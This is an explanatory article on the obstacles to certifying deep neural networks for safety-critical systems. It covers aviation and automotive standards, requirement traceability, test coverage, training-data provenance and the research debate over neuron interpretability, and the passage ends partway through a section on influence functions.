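# Why deep neural networks are hard to certify for safety-critical use: traceability, test design and training-data diversity

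## What does certifying software require, and how does a neural network differ?

Certification is a formal finding, usually by a public authority, that a product meets its safety requirements. Airliners need it before they carry passengers, and cars and medical devices go through comparable procedures, although who does the checking varies. These procedures cover software when it is part of a safety-critical system, meaning one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage. The accepted methods for showing that such software is safe enough were developed for programs that people write line by line from requirements. They do not fit deep neural networks well, because a network learns its behaviour from examples. Networks now recognise objects in camera images much better than hand-written programs do, so manufacturers want to use them in safety-critical systems.

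In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, a review of 217 papers, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) adopt a definition of certification as written assurance from a third party that a product "conforms to specified requirements". That assurance is only as good as the requirements, which someone must first be able to write down.

### How severity sets the amount of evidence

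The main guidance on aviation software is DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA (American) and EUROCAE (European) completed in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both recognise it as one acceptable way to show compliance, but it is not law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) allows other methods, as does EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), provided that they ensure an equivalent level of software safety.

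Engineers start from the whole aircraft and work out what would happen if each function failed. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts these failure conditions by severity and requires the more severe ones to be less probable. For a pump or a relay, engineers can estimate a failure rate from tests and service records. Software does not wear out. An error in it is present from the start and causes a failure whenever a triggering input arrives. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) accordingly holds that the statistical quality assurance methods used for physical devices do not apply to software. DO-178C requires evidence instead of a failure rate, and the amount depends on the software's assurance level, which is set by the worst effect an error could have.

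| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety, or serious or fatal injuries | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a significantly smaller safety margin or heavier crew workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: for example, a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
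| E | None | 0 | 0 |

An objective is something the developer has to show, for instance that the source code complies with the lowest-level requirements, which need no further detail. An independent check is one done by someone other than the author.

For cars, ISO 26262 grades each hazard on the severity of the likely injuries (S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could do harm (E0 to E4), and how hard it would be for the driver to prevent the harm (C0 to C3). The top score on all three gives ASIL D, the strictest automotive level. Each step down on any scale generally lowers the level by one, so a fatal and uncontrollable hazard that can arise only in very rare conditions is rated ASIL A. Hazards rated below ASIL A need only ordinary quality management.

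A pedestrian detector that errs on the side of caution is not automatically safer, because the driver can compensate for some of its errors but not others. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator, and published it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* with its complete safety case (the structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use). They found two hazards. The system might miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, but the driver is still watching the road and can brake. Or it might brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian. This "ghost braking" can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it.

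### From a requirement to a line of code

SMIRK contains hand-written code as well as a network, and a simplified version of its braking rule is small enough to trace through every level of the chain. The terms come from DO-178C, but the automotive chain has much the same structure.

The system requirement is that the car shall brake by itself if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. No programmer can code "imminent". The high-level requirement settles its meaning: the software shall command full braking when an object ahead is less than four seconds from impact and that object is a pedestrian. The low-level requirement fixes what remains, such as the name and unit of each input, the exact comparison and the output in every other case. DO-178C defines low-level requirements as those from which programmers can write source code "without further information". Here the code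 is short:

```
brake := NONE;
if ttc < 4.0 and pedestrian then
   brake := FULL;
end if;
```

Traceability is the set of recorded links between requirements, design, code, data and tests, so that each item can be justified by another. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a typical link as a requirement number written in a comment above a function. The practice is useful mostly when an engineer tries to write the comment and cannot find a requirement to cite.

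Each link is meant to expose a particular kind of mistake. Reviewers compare the system requirement with the high-level requirement to check that no intention has been lost. If the high-level requirement left out the words about a pedestrian, the code could satisfy it and the car would brake for traffic cones. They compare the high-level and low-level requirements to find errors of detail, such as a requirement that assumes seconds when the radar reports milliseconds. Engineers check the link between low-level requirements and code in both directions. They look for requirements with no corresponding code, which somebody probably forgot to implement, and for code with no corresponding requirement, which is unnecessary or, worse, does something nobody wanted, such as a leftover line that switches the brakes off for bench tests.

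Testers also derive their tests from the requirements. A tester concludes from the requirement that a pedestrian at 3.9 seconds must trigger full braking and a pedestrian at exactly 4.0 seconds must trigger none. If the programmer typed "less than or equal to", the second test fails. Hayhurst and colleagues warn against deriving tests from the code instead, because testers then tend to take whatever the code does as the expected result, and because no such test can reveal a requirement that is missing from the code.

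The chain does not reveal a bad system requirement, or a bad number copied faithfully at every link. If four seconds is too late to start braking, a pedestrian may still die even though every link is in order. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C for the FAA and found that it shows that software meets its requirements. Safety is handled by a separate assessment, which also assigns the assurance level. Borg and colleagues did check their four seconds against calculated braking distances. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car travels about 78 metres in that time.

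### Structural coverage

A program can pass every test and still contain lines that no test has run. Structural coverage is the share of a program's parts that a set of tests exercises, and DO-178C uses it to judge whether the tests drawn from the requirements were thorough. For example, the decision in the braking rule depends on two conditions, A ("less than four seconds") and B ("pedestrian"). The table gives the correct outcome for each combination of A and B, and the outcome that each of three programming mistakes would produce.

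| A | B | Correct: A and B | Slip: A or B | Slip: only A | Slip: only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | brake | brake | brake | brake |
| true | false | no | brake | brake | no |
| false | true | no | brake | no | brake |
| false | false | no | no | no | no |

Statement coverage requires every statement to run at least once. The test in the top row achieves this alone, but the correct code and all three slips give the same result on it. Decision coverage requires the decision as a whole to come out both true and false. The tests in the top and bottom rows together achieve this, but all three slips still pass both.

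Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The first three rows do this. Only A changes between the first and third rows, only B changes between the first and second, and the outcome changes both times. Each of the slips gives a wrong answer in at least one of these rows.

Testing every combination would be even more thorough, but the number of combinations doubles with each added condition, whereas MC/DC can require as few as n + 1 tests for n conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues report that about four-fifths of the logical expressions in five Level A avionics units from 1995 had a single condition, but two expressions had 36 or more. At a hundred tests a second, testing all the combinations of 36 inputs would take about 22 years, while MC/DC could require as few as 37 tests.

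When requirements-based tests leave some code unexercised, either the tests or the requirements have a gap, or the code should not be there. Coverage analysis therefore complements traceability by giving a second way to find functions that nobody asked for. DO-178C requires statement coverage at Levels A, B and C, decision coverage at Levels A and B, and MC/DC only at Level A. At Level D it requires neither structural coverage nor low-level requirements.

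The chain is a convention with a good history, but it is unproven. Graydon and Holloway observe in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that aviation software has a good safety record but that little is known about whether the standards themselves work. Holloway and Graydon also found that DO-178C and its supporting documents often give no reason why a particular group of objectives should suffice. Still, a new technology that cannot follow the chain has no equally long history to offer instead.

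### How a network gets its behaviour

According to Tambon and colleagues, programmers build ordinary software deductively, by writing down the rules, whereas machine learning derives its rules inductively, from data. The individual parts of a neural network are simple.

A camera image enters the network as a long list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. The basic unit, a neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

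y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

With inputs 0.5 and 0.2, weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 0.1, the neuron's sum is 0.5 and so is its output. If the second input rises to 0.6, the sum falls to −0.7 and the ReLU makes the output zero. A layer is a set of neurons working in parallel, and its outputs are the inputs of the next layer. A network with many layers is called deep. The ReLU makes depth useful, because layers of weighted sums with nothing between them would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

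In a trained network, some neurons respond strongly to an edge at a certain angle or to something shaped like a leg. A feature is a pattern in the input that the network has learned to respond to, represented by one neuron or a combination of neurons. SMIRK's detector is a version of YOLO, a widely used design that divides the image into a grid. For each cell, the network predicts boxes around possible objects and a confidence score for each box.

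The weights begin as more or less random numbers, and training adjusts them. For supervised learning, the kind that matters here, developers collect samples and attach to each a label with the correct output, such as a box around every pedestrian. They also choose a loss function, which turns the difference between the network's output and the label into one number. A common loss for a yes-or-no question is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. If the image does contain a pedestrian, an output of 0.9 costs about 0.1, an output of 0.6 about 0.5, and an output of 0.1 about 2.3. The training program then calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

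w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η the size of the step. It repeats this over the whole collection of samples, many times. At no point does a person choose a weight.

A network can do well on its training samples by fitting their incidental features, so developers divide the data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to compare designs. After checking the validation score, they change the layers or the learning settings and train again. Every choice made to suit the validation images makes that score slightly too optimistic, so developers don't use the test set until they plan no further changes. Terms vary. AMLAS, the University of York method that Borg and colleagues followed, uses the terms development data, internal test data and verification data, and requires that the verification data have had no influence on training.

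### Where the chain breaks for a pedestrian detector

The braking rule takes `pedestrian` as an input, and in SMIRK the network supplies its value. The chain for that variable starts out normally, with the same system requirement as before, which Borg and colleagues refine into requirements on the detector. For objects less than four seconds from impact, the detector must reach 93% accuracy within 80 metres, miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and stay within a limit on false detections per image. It must also work whatever the pedestrian's size, appearance or upright pose.

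An engineer can check a network against these requirements, but unlike most software requirements, they allow some failures. A comparison such as `ttc < 4.0` that failed 7% of the time would be a bug. Aravantinos and Diehl accept that nobody can expect a network to pass all its tests, given the kind of problem networks are used for. At ten frames a second, missing one may do little harm, and another SMIRK requirement limits how often the detector may miss a pedestrian across five consecutive frames.

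Neural networks lack the next level down, the low-level requirements. Such a requirement would have to define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, precisely enough that a programmer could code it without further information. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that this is generally impossible wherever a network is worth using, because if engineers could split the task into such steps, they could program the steps by hand. They propose substitutes, including the training set. The difficulty comes more from the task than from the network, so a better network seems unlikely to remove it. A few general routines for multiplying and adding, plus a file of weights, take the place of source code. Engineers can trace the routines to a design, but they can't trace an individual weight to the requirement it serves. Structural coverage doesn't help much either, since almost any single image runs nearly all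 of the routines.

How much this matters depends on the assurance level. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that a machine-learned model cannot meet the traceability objectives of DO-178C, but that this has no effect at Level D, because the objectives for low-level requirements apply only from Level C upwards. For cars, ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a network that overlooks a pedestrian may be running exactly as its developers built it. Borg and colleagues therefore also work to ISO 21448, a companion standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction.

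Without a detailed specification of a pedestrian, developers rely more on the operational design domain (ODD), a description of the conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as weather, light, speed and place. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately tiny, covering only single-lane asphalt roads through open green fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. One requirement is that the detector work properly in every situation within this domain. Even here, the camera could produce far more different images than developers could collect or test.

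Each of those tests also needs a correct answer to compare with the output, and the source of that answer is called the test oracle. For the braking rule, the oracle is the requirement itself, because a tester can use it to work out the correct command for any pair of inputs. A tester cannot work out the position of a pedestrian in a new photograph from a requirement. Either a person has to look at the picture and draw the box, or the picture has to come from a simulator that records where it placed each figure.

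Neural networks are hard to certify for three reasons. The features a network learns are not traceable to requirements or to the training samples that produced them. Engineers also have no agreed way to design test cases for a network, and no agreed measure of whether its training data are diverse enough for real-world use.

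## Why can a network's weights not be traced to requirements?

A trace can be as simple as a requirement number in a comment above a function. It does not prove that the function is right, but Aravantinos and Diehl regard it as a practical substitute for a proper argument, because the engineer who writes it at least has to think about what justifies the code. There is some evidence that tracing helps in ordinary software. In Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues' *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), the proceedings of a meeting of traceability researchers, Patrick Mäder describes an experiment in which 71 people did programming tasks on existing projects, half of them with trace links and half without. With the links they were 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. Presumably the links helped because they led to code that a person could read and change, which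 a link to a file of weights does not do.

### The missing layer

When engineers refine a high-level requirement, they split the function into smaller functions and, at the same time, write low-level requirements for each. DO-178C separates the results into a software architecture and a set of low-level requirements.

Most networks lack this layer because, as Aravantinos and Diehl argue, engineers who could split the task up this way would program it by hand. In computer vision, engineers worked on their own decompositions for decades, and networks then learned better ones in training. Documenting a network more carefully will therefore not supply the missing requirements.

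Some networks are exceptions because they replace a program that already works. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes a Collins Aerospace function that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. A compact network does the job of a slower conventional algorithm, so it was evidently possible to write that function down.

Engineers can also specify part of a task. In their survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) call "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept, but they also discuss partial specifications, such as representing a person in an image as a jointed wire frame. Older pedestrian detectors used such descriptions with some success. Networks have since surpassed them, which tends to support Aravantinos and Diehl.

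### Substitutes for the missing documents

Low-level requirements and an architecture are enough for a programmer to write the code. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore look for the inputs that are enough for training software to produce the network. They identify the training set, the network's architecture and what they call the learning configuration, which is everything else that affects the result: the loss function, step size, random seeds, and software and hardware versions.

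| Conventional software | Software with a network |
|---|---|
| System and high-level requirements | Unchanged |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training set, network architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | Hand-written code for the architecture, plus the trained weights |
| High-level tests | Validation and test sets |
| Low-level tests | None |
| Executable code | Unchanged |

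The substitutes for low-level requirements, such as the step size and the loss function, are enough to produce the program but are much harder to review. A reviewer can check a low-level requirement against the one above it, but can't check a step size of 0.001 against "detect pedestrians". The loss function is closer to a statement of intent, because an engineer can use it to penalize a missed pedestrian more than a false alarm.

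Most of the intent behind a neural network is in its training data. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) describes the knowledge in a training set as an implicit specification. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly describes a model as a "learned specification derived from data", and notes that such a system can behave incorrectly even when its code is correct. The two papers are not independent, because Diehl is an author of both.

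A specification made of labelled examples contains no definitions. If one person labels somebody on a scooter as a pedestrian and another does not, the training set contains both interpretations. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average matched only 81% of their own earlier labels. Pedestrians are probably easier to label than web pages, but a person's labels for them may still vary over time, whereas a written requirement stays the same until someone edits it.

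### Tracing images to "urban context"

If the training set replaces low-level requirements, each image in it needs a link to a high-level requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl give the example "The function shall recognize obstacles in urban context". An engineer with 10,000 street images could truthfully link all of them to this requirement in a minute, even if they all showed the same street on the same morning. The links would not reveal superfluous images or missing situations, which are the faults that traces are meant to expose.

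As a remedy, Aravantinos and Diehl propose a domain coverage model, an extra document between the requirement and the data. It divides the domain into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each part links to the requirement, and each image links to the part it shows. Suppose 7,000 of the images link to two-way streets, 2,900 to one-way streets, 100 to roundabouts and none to tram crossings. The lack of images for tram crossings reveals a gap in the data, much as a requirement without code reveals a forgotten function. A new picture of a motorway inside the city limits would fit none of the parts, so somebody would have to decide whether "urban" includes it.

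The 7,000 two-way streets have the original problem on a smaller scale, which suggests that this part is too coarse. An engineer might split it by junctions or parked cars. But if the parts are as fine as "two-way street with a cyclist, a delivery van and fresh snow", most of them will never have an image. Aravantinos and Diehl do not specify how many images are too many or too few for one part. They expect engineers to choose the level of detail after seeing some of the data, which reverses the usual order of writing requirements before implementing them. They accept this because traceability concerns whether the finished documents agree, whatever order people wrote them in. They would treat complex labels the same way, for example by checking that pedestrians appear in all relevant positions in the picture.

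The SAFECOMP conference rejected the paper in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl printed the anonymous reviews as an appendix. One reviewer objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that a trained network will meet its high-level requirements. This seems right, because the model can justify including an image in the training set but does not show what the network learned from it. If every roundabout picture was taken at noon, the network may perform badly at roundabouts at dusk, and the links will still look complete unless somebody included the time of day in the model. Another reviewer complained that the idea takes up only about half a page and resembles existing descriptions of operating conditions. Shahbeigi and Hawkins also wanted more detail before judging whether it could be applied.

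### Links into the network or links to examples

The domain coverage model connects requirements to data but not to the network itself. Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán, in an abstract for Antoniol and colleagues' proceedings, asked where a trace from a requirement such as stopping for crossing pedestrians ought to end. It could end at specific parts of the network, if people could interpret them, or at training examples, perhaps a million images of crossing pedestrians. They also mention a third possibility, a "safety cage", which is a separate mechanism around the network that limits the harm its errors can do. Engineers can write ordinary requirements for a cage, so the trace need not enter the network. However, a cage meant to catch missed pedestrians needs its own way to detect them. Borg, Englund and Durán leave the choice to future research.

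Cheng and colleagues proposed replacing the links between specification and code with links between neurons and features. For each neuron, engineers would state the input condition that activates it. Their case study was a network that suggests lane changes and acceleration on a motorway, using 84 numbers about the car, its neighbours and the road. They concluded that techniques such as deconvolution, which works back from a neuron's response to the input pattern that caused it, could make a network only partly understandable.

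Better techniques have appeared since then, although whether neurons have clear meanings is a separate question. Even perfect labels would leave part of the traceability chain missing. Suppose engineers establish that a neuron in a pedestrian detector responds to a round shape above a vertical edge. This might be a sensible way to find a head and body, or it might make the car brake for lollipop-shaped road signs. With ordinary code, a reviewer would check the behaviour against a low-level requirement. The neuron has no such requirement, so the reviewer knows what it does but has nothing to compare it with. Labels could still expose some plainly unwanted behaviour, such as a neuron responding to a camera maker's watermark.

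The aviation industry's standards committee on AI, SAE G-34 and EUROCAE WG-114, also finds the traceability gap at the level of detailed design. According to SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the existing standards assume that humans design software for other humans to understand and that source code is traceable to functional requirements. With machine learning, the machine develops the low-level design, which is "not directly traceable to functional needs". The word "directly" leaves room for indirect links, which are much easier to make. The committee had already published this concern about traceability in EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), which analyses why the existing standards cannot be relied on for AI, and it has since been drafting a new standard.

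### Recording where a model came from

Engineers can trace the model as a whole rather than its individual weights. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, did this at the aviation company Xwing for a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. Their approach starts from the fact that, if nothing in the process is random, the output depends only on the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the finished network and the input image. The first four stay fixed in flight, so developers can record them in advance.

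Xwing manages its data as programmers manage source code. Images never change, while labels and datasets have numbered versions. Each item has a digital fingerprint that reveals any alteration. When a training run starts, the system records the versions of the code, data, software libraries, graphics processors and drivers. Gariel and colleagues also switched off the sources of randomness in the training software, so they can use these records to train the network again and get the same file, byte for byte.

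If somebody finds a wrong label, these links show which models were trained on it. They also let a certifier check that no image from the final test set was used in training. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that such records help engineers find the root causes of anomalies and confirm that the delivered model came from a known training run. Aravantinos and Diehl also favour recording which dataset version was used to train each set of weights, because developers easily lose track of it.

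However, complete records do not explain the weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) gives four reasons why weights are hard to trace to architecture and data: complexity, lack of transparency, randomness and scale. Xwing removed the randomness but not the other three. Gariel and colleagues still treat the trained network as a black box and judge it by its statistical performance. On 379 test images, its average precision (a combined score for missed and false detections) was 79%, and the network did worse at longer range.

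A record of where a network came from does not explain why it behaves as it does. In a case study, Cheng and colleagues trained several networks on the same data, then calculated the highest leftward speed that each could suggest with another vehicle on the car's left. It was about 0.5 metres per second for a network with four layers of 20 neurons, 2.1 with 25 neurons per layer, and 1.7 with 50. A perfect version record would list the same data for all three networks and different numbers of neurons per layer. An engineer could not have used it to predict which network would be the safest, or to explain the difference afterwards.

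Aravantinos and Diehl propose recording the reasons for changes to a network's architecture. Developers arrive at an architecture by trial and error, so each new version would link to the previous one and to its score on an agreed metric. The metric should suit the function and might, for instance, tolerate mistaking a car for a pedestrian but not the reverse. Developers would have to show that each change was an improvement, which ordinary version control does not require.

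A developer could cheat by presenting the final version as a lucky first attempt. One possible countermeasure is to make everyone start from a catalogue of simple networks and add one layer at a time, but some designs work only once they have enough layers. A more basic limitation is that the score measures the whole network, so a rise from 91% to 93% may justify keeping the new version but not the value of any particular weight.

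Repeatable training at least lets an engineer experiment by removing a group of images, training again and seeing what changes. Each experiment requires a full training run.

### Where the trace ends in recent work

In their 2025 survey, Shahbeigi and Hawkins found few concrete solutions for traceability. Recent work mostly derives requirements for the data or for the model as a whole. *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems* (Hassine, 2025) organises the requirements a dataset should meet before use. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) refines requirements for data, model and system together, and uses failures to find alternatives. EASA's framework sets objectives but offers little method for meeting them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) describes tracing from operating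 conditions to the network as a key remaining challenge.

A worked example from the University of York shows that a safety requirement can now be traced down to performance thresholds for a network, with a written justification for each link. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) start with a car that steers itself along a motorway lane and must stay within a safe area, with a probability of failure below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derive a requirement that the perception system's estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. They then require the network that detects lane markings to have an accuracy of at least 0.889, a recall (the share of real markings that it finds) above 0.910, and a precision (the share of its detections that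 are real) above 0.995.

Some of the justifications are weak. A calculation of how errors persist from frame to frame gives a required accuracy of 0.973. Shahbeigi and colleagues then lower it to 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. They cite other safeguards and validation results but give no further calculation. They also limit the mean squared position error to "0.66 m", although a squared error has to be in square metres. A mean squared error of 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres allowed. A reader can find these problems because the links are written down, which is a fair reason to write them down. The trace ends at the performance of the whole network, and Shahbeigi and colleagues leave requirements on the dataset to future work.

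*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) continues the trace down to the weights. The network, developed at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off from 14 flight measurements, each sampled 25 times. The paper assumes Level C, at which DO-178C calls for low-level requirements. Nobody can state in advance what the output should be for a given set of measurements, so the high-level requirements are statistical. For example, the average error must be below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, and in tests it was 1.9%.

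Valot and colleagues nevertheless write low-level requirements. Some specify how the software carries out the network's arithmetic, and others simply list the value of every weight, with a checksum to detect corruption. DO-178C already has a category for such values, the parameter data item, which covers data that influence a program's behaviour without changing its executable code. They also require the installed network to give exactly the same outputs as the trained one. On the test data, the installed network did so in eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler settings and number format. In the ninth, the compiler used an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, which rounds differently.

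A programmer could implement these requirements without further information, so they fit DO-178C's definition. Engineers can trace the installed software to the listed weights, bit by bit. But they can explain a particular weight's value only by saying that training produced it and that the network as a whole passed its tests.

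## Can a learned feature be traced back to the training samples behind it?

Engineers would come closer to explaining a network's weights if they could trace something the network has learned back to the training samples that produced it. They first have to identify a feature, for instance by showing that a neuron in a pedestrian detector responds to heads and shoulders. Then they have to estimate how much each training image contributed to that response, which is called training-data attribution. Even a perfect list of those images is of little use if the engineers have misidentified the feature and the neuron actually responds to rucksack straps.

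### Identifying a feature

The quickest method is to run many images through the network, record how strongly one neuron responds to each, and look at the images with the strongest responses. If they all show wheels, the engineer labels it a wheel neuron. This method ignores the weaker responses, which are far more numerous, and it does not establish which shared property the neuron responds to, because the same top images can fit more than one label. For example, a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as a neuron that detects two unrelated things. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire now argues that the neuron responds to a V shape common to both.

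A linear probe starts from a concept instead of a neuron. Engineers collect some images that contain the concept and some that do not, run them through the network as far as one layer, and record that layer's outputs, a₁ to aₙ. They then fit a simple classifier to these numbers:

score = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + vₙaₙ + c

A positive score means the concept is present. If the probe also sorts new images correctly, the layer must contain information that distinguishes them. The numbers v₁ to vₙ define a direction in the space of the layer's outputs, which can involve hundreds of neurons. A probe can therefore find a feature that no single neuron represents.

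However, the rest of the network may not use that information. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild et al., 2026) tested this in a network that recognises individual gorillas in photographs from the wild. Its training on gorillas used only the identity of each animal, but a probe could still read off the animal's sex. Given random photographs of one male and one female, both gorillas not used in training, the probe gave the male the higher score up to 91% of the time. The researchers then added a multiple of the probe's direction to the outputs of one layer and let the remaining layers run as usual. After a moderate push towards the opposite sex, 24% of the photographs switched from a closest match of the same sex to one of the opposite sex. Pushes in random directions had this effect on fewer than 4%, so the network evidently uses the information when it compares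 gorillas.

Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason. In Nolting and colleagues' polar bear dataset, two of the zoos had only females, so a probe could identify a bear's sex from its enclosure. They tested the probe on a zoo left out of its training data, and it made no errors, but that test included only two bears.

### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

Cheng and colleagues' proposal to link neurons to features for certification assumes that neurons have meanings worth recording. Until recently, many researchers doubted this because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons, with little interference between combinations. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes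 this explanation from polysemanticity itself.

If this is right, engineers have to untangle a network before they can label its parts. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's outputs as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. This is awkward for certification because the labels would describe an approximation of the network rather than the original installed on the aircraft.

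*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Better tools, newer models and a more careful idea of what counts as one job explain part of the difference. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think these inputs were unrelated.

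Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by looking at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that contributes the name "John" both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, and an automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

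A useful label should also let someone predict what the neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave written descriptions of neurons to a second model, which judged whether each neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, a fairly easy comparison because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, they used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations word by word, and the simulation reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. They also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

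Some researchers doubt that this makes networks easy to understand. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings are understood. The dispute is partly about definitions. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several tests for whether a neuron has a single meaning, such as whether it has a short description or plays one causal role, and that the same neuron can pass one test and fail another.

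Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a large model can use too many of them for a reviewer to read when explaining a single output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as sparse autoencoders do, but a sparse description of a large model can still be long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest.

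Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models, while a pedestrian detector processes images. The main exception is Cammarata's work on InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. If this also holds for detectors, developers could choose an architecture partly for how easy its neurons are to interpret. However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, combinations of neurons gave explanations that were more complete and easier to understand than single neurons did. AlexNet lacks the improvements that Cammarata credits, so the two findings may be compatible.

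Neurons can also be interpretable without matching the concepts an engineer cares about. *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) studied TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, on four prediction tasks with emergency-department records. It compared the network's neurons with several hundred diagnostic categories, from broad ones such as circulatory disease to specific conditions. Fewer than 1% of the neurons had a statistically significant and selective link to any category. The others may well respond to something a doctor could recognise, but they don't correspond to terms that would appear in the system's requirements.

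When the concept is known in advance, a probe, which is a classifier trained on labelled examples, is probably still the better choice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than such classifiers.

### What it means for a sample to contribute

Suppose an engineer has found a feature and wants to know how much a particular training image contributed to it. The standard definition of this contribution is counterfactual. If φ is a number that describes the network's behaviour, the contribution is the difference in φ between the original network and one retrained without the image.

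Retraining without each of 10,000 images in turn takes 10,000 extra training runs. It may take many more, because two runs with different random starting weights give different networks even on identical data. Engineers can average over several runs, or switch off the randomness as Xwing did. Removing images one at a time also misses the effect of duplicates. If a feature depends on having at least one of two nearly identical frames from the same video, removing either one may change nothing.

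Influence functions avoid the retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. The idea is to calculate how the weights would shift if one sample counted slightly less in the total loss, and then to extrapolate to the case where it does not count at all. When sample z is removed, the estimated change in φ is

Δφ ≈ ∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

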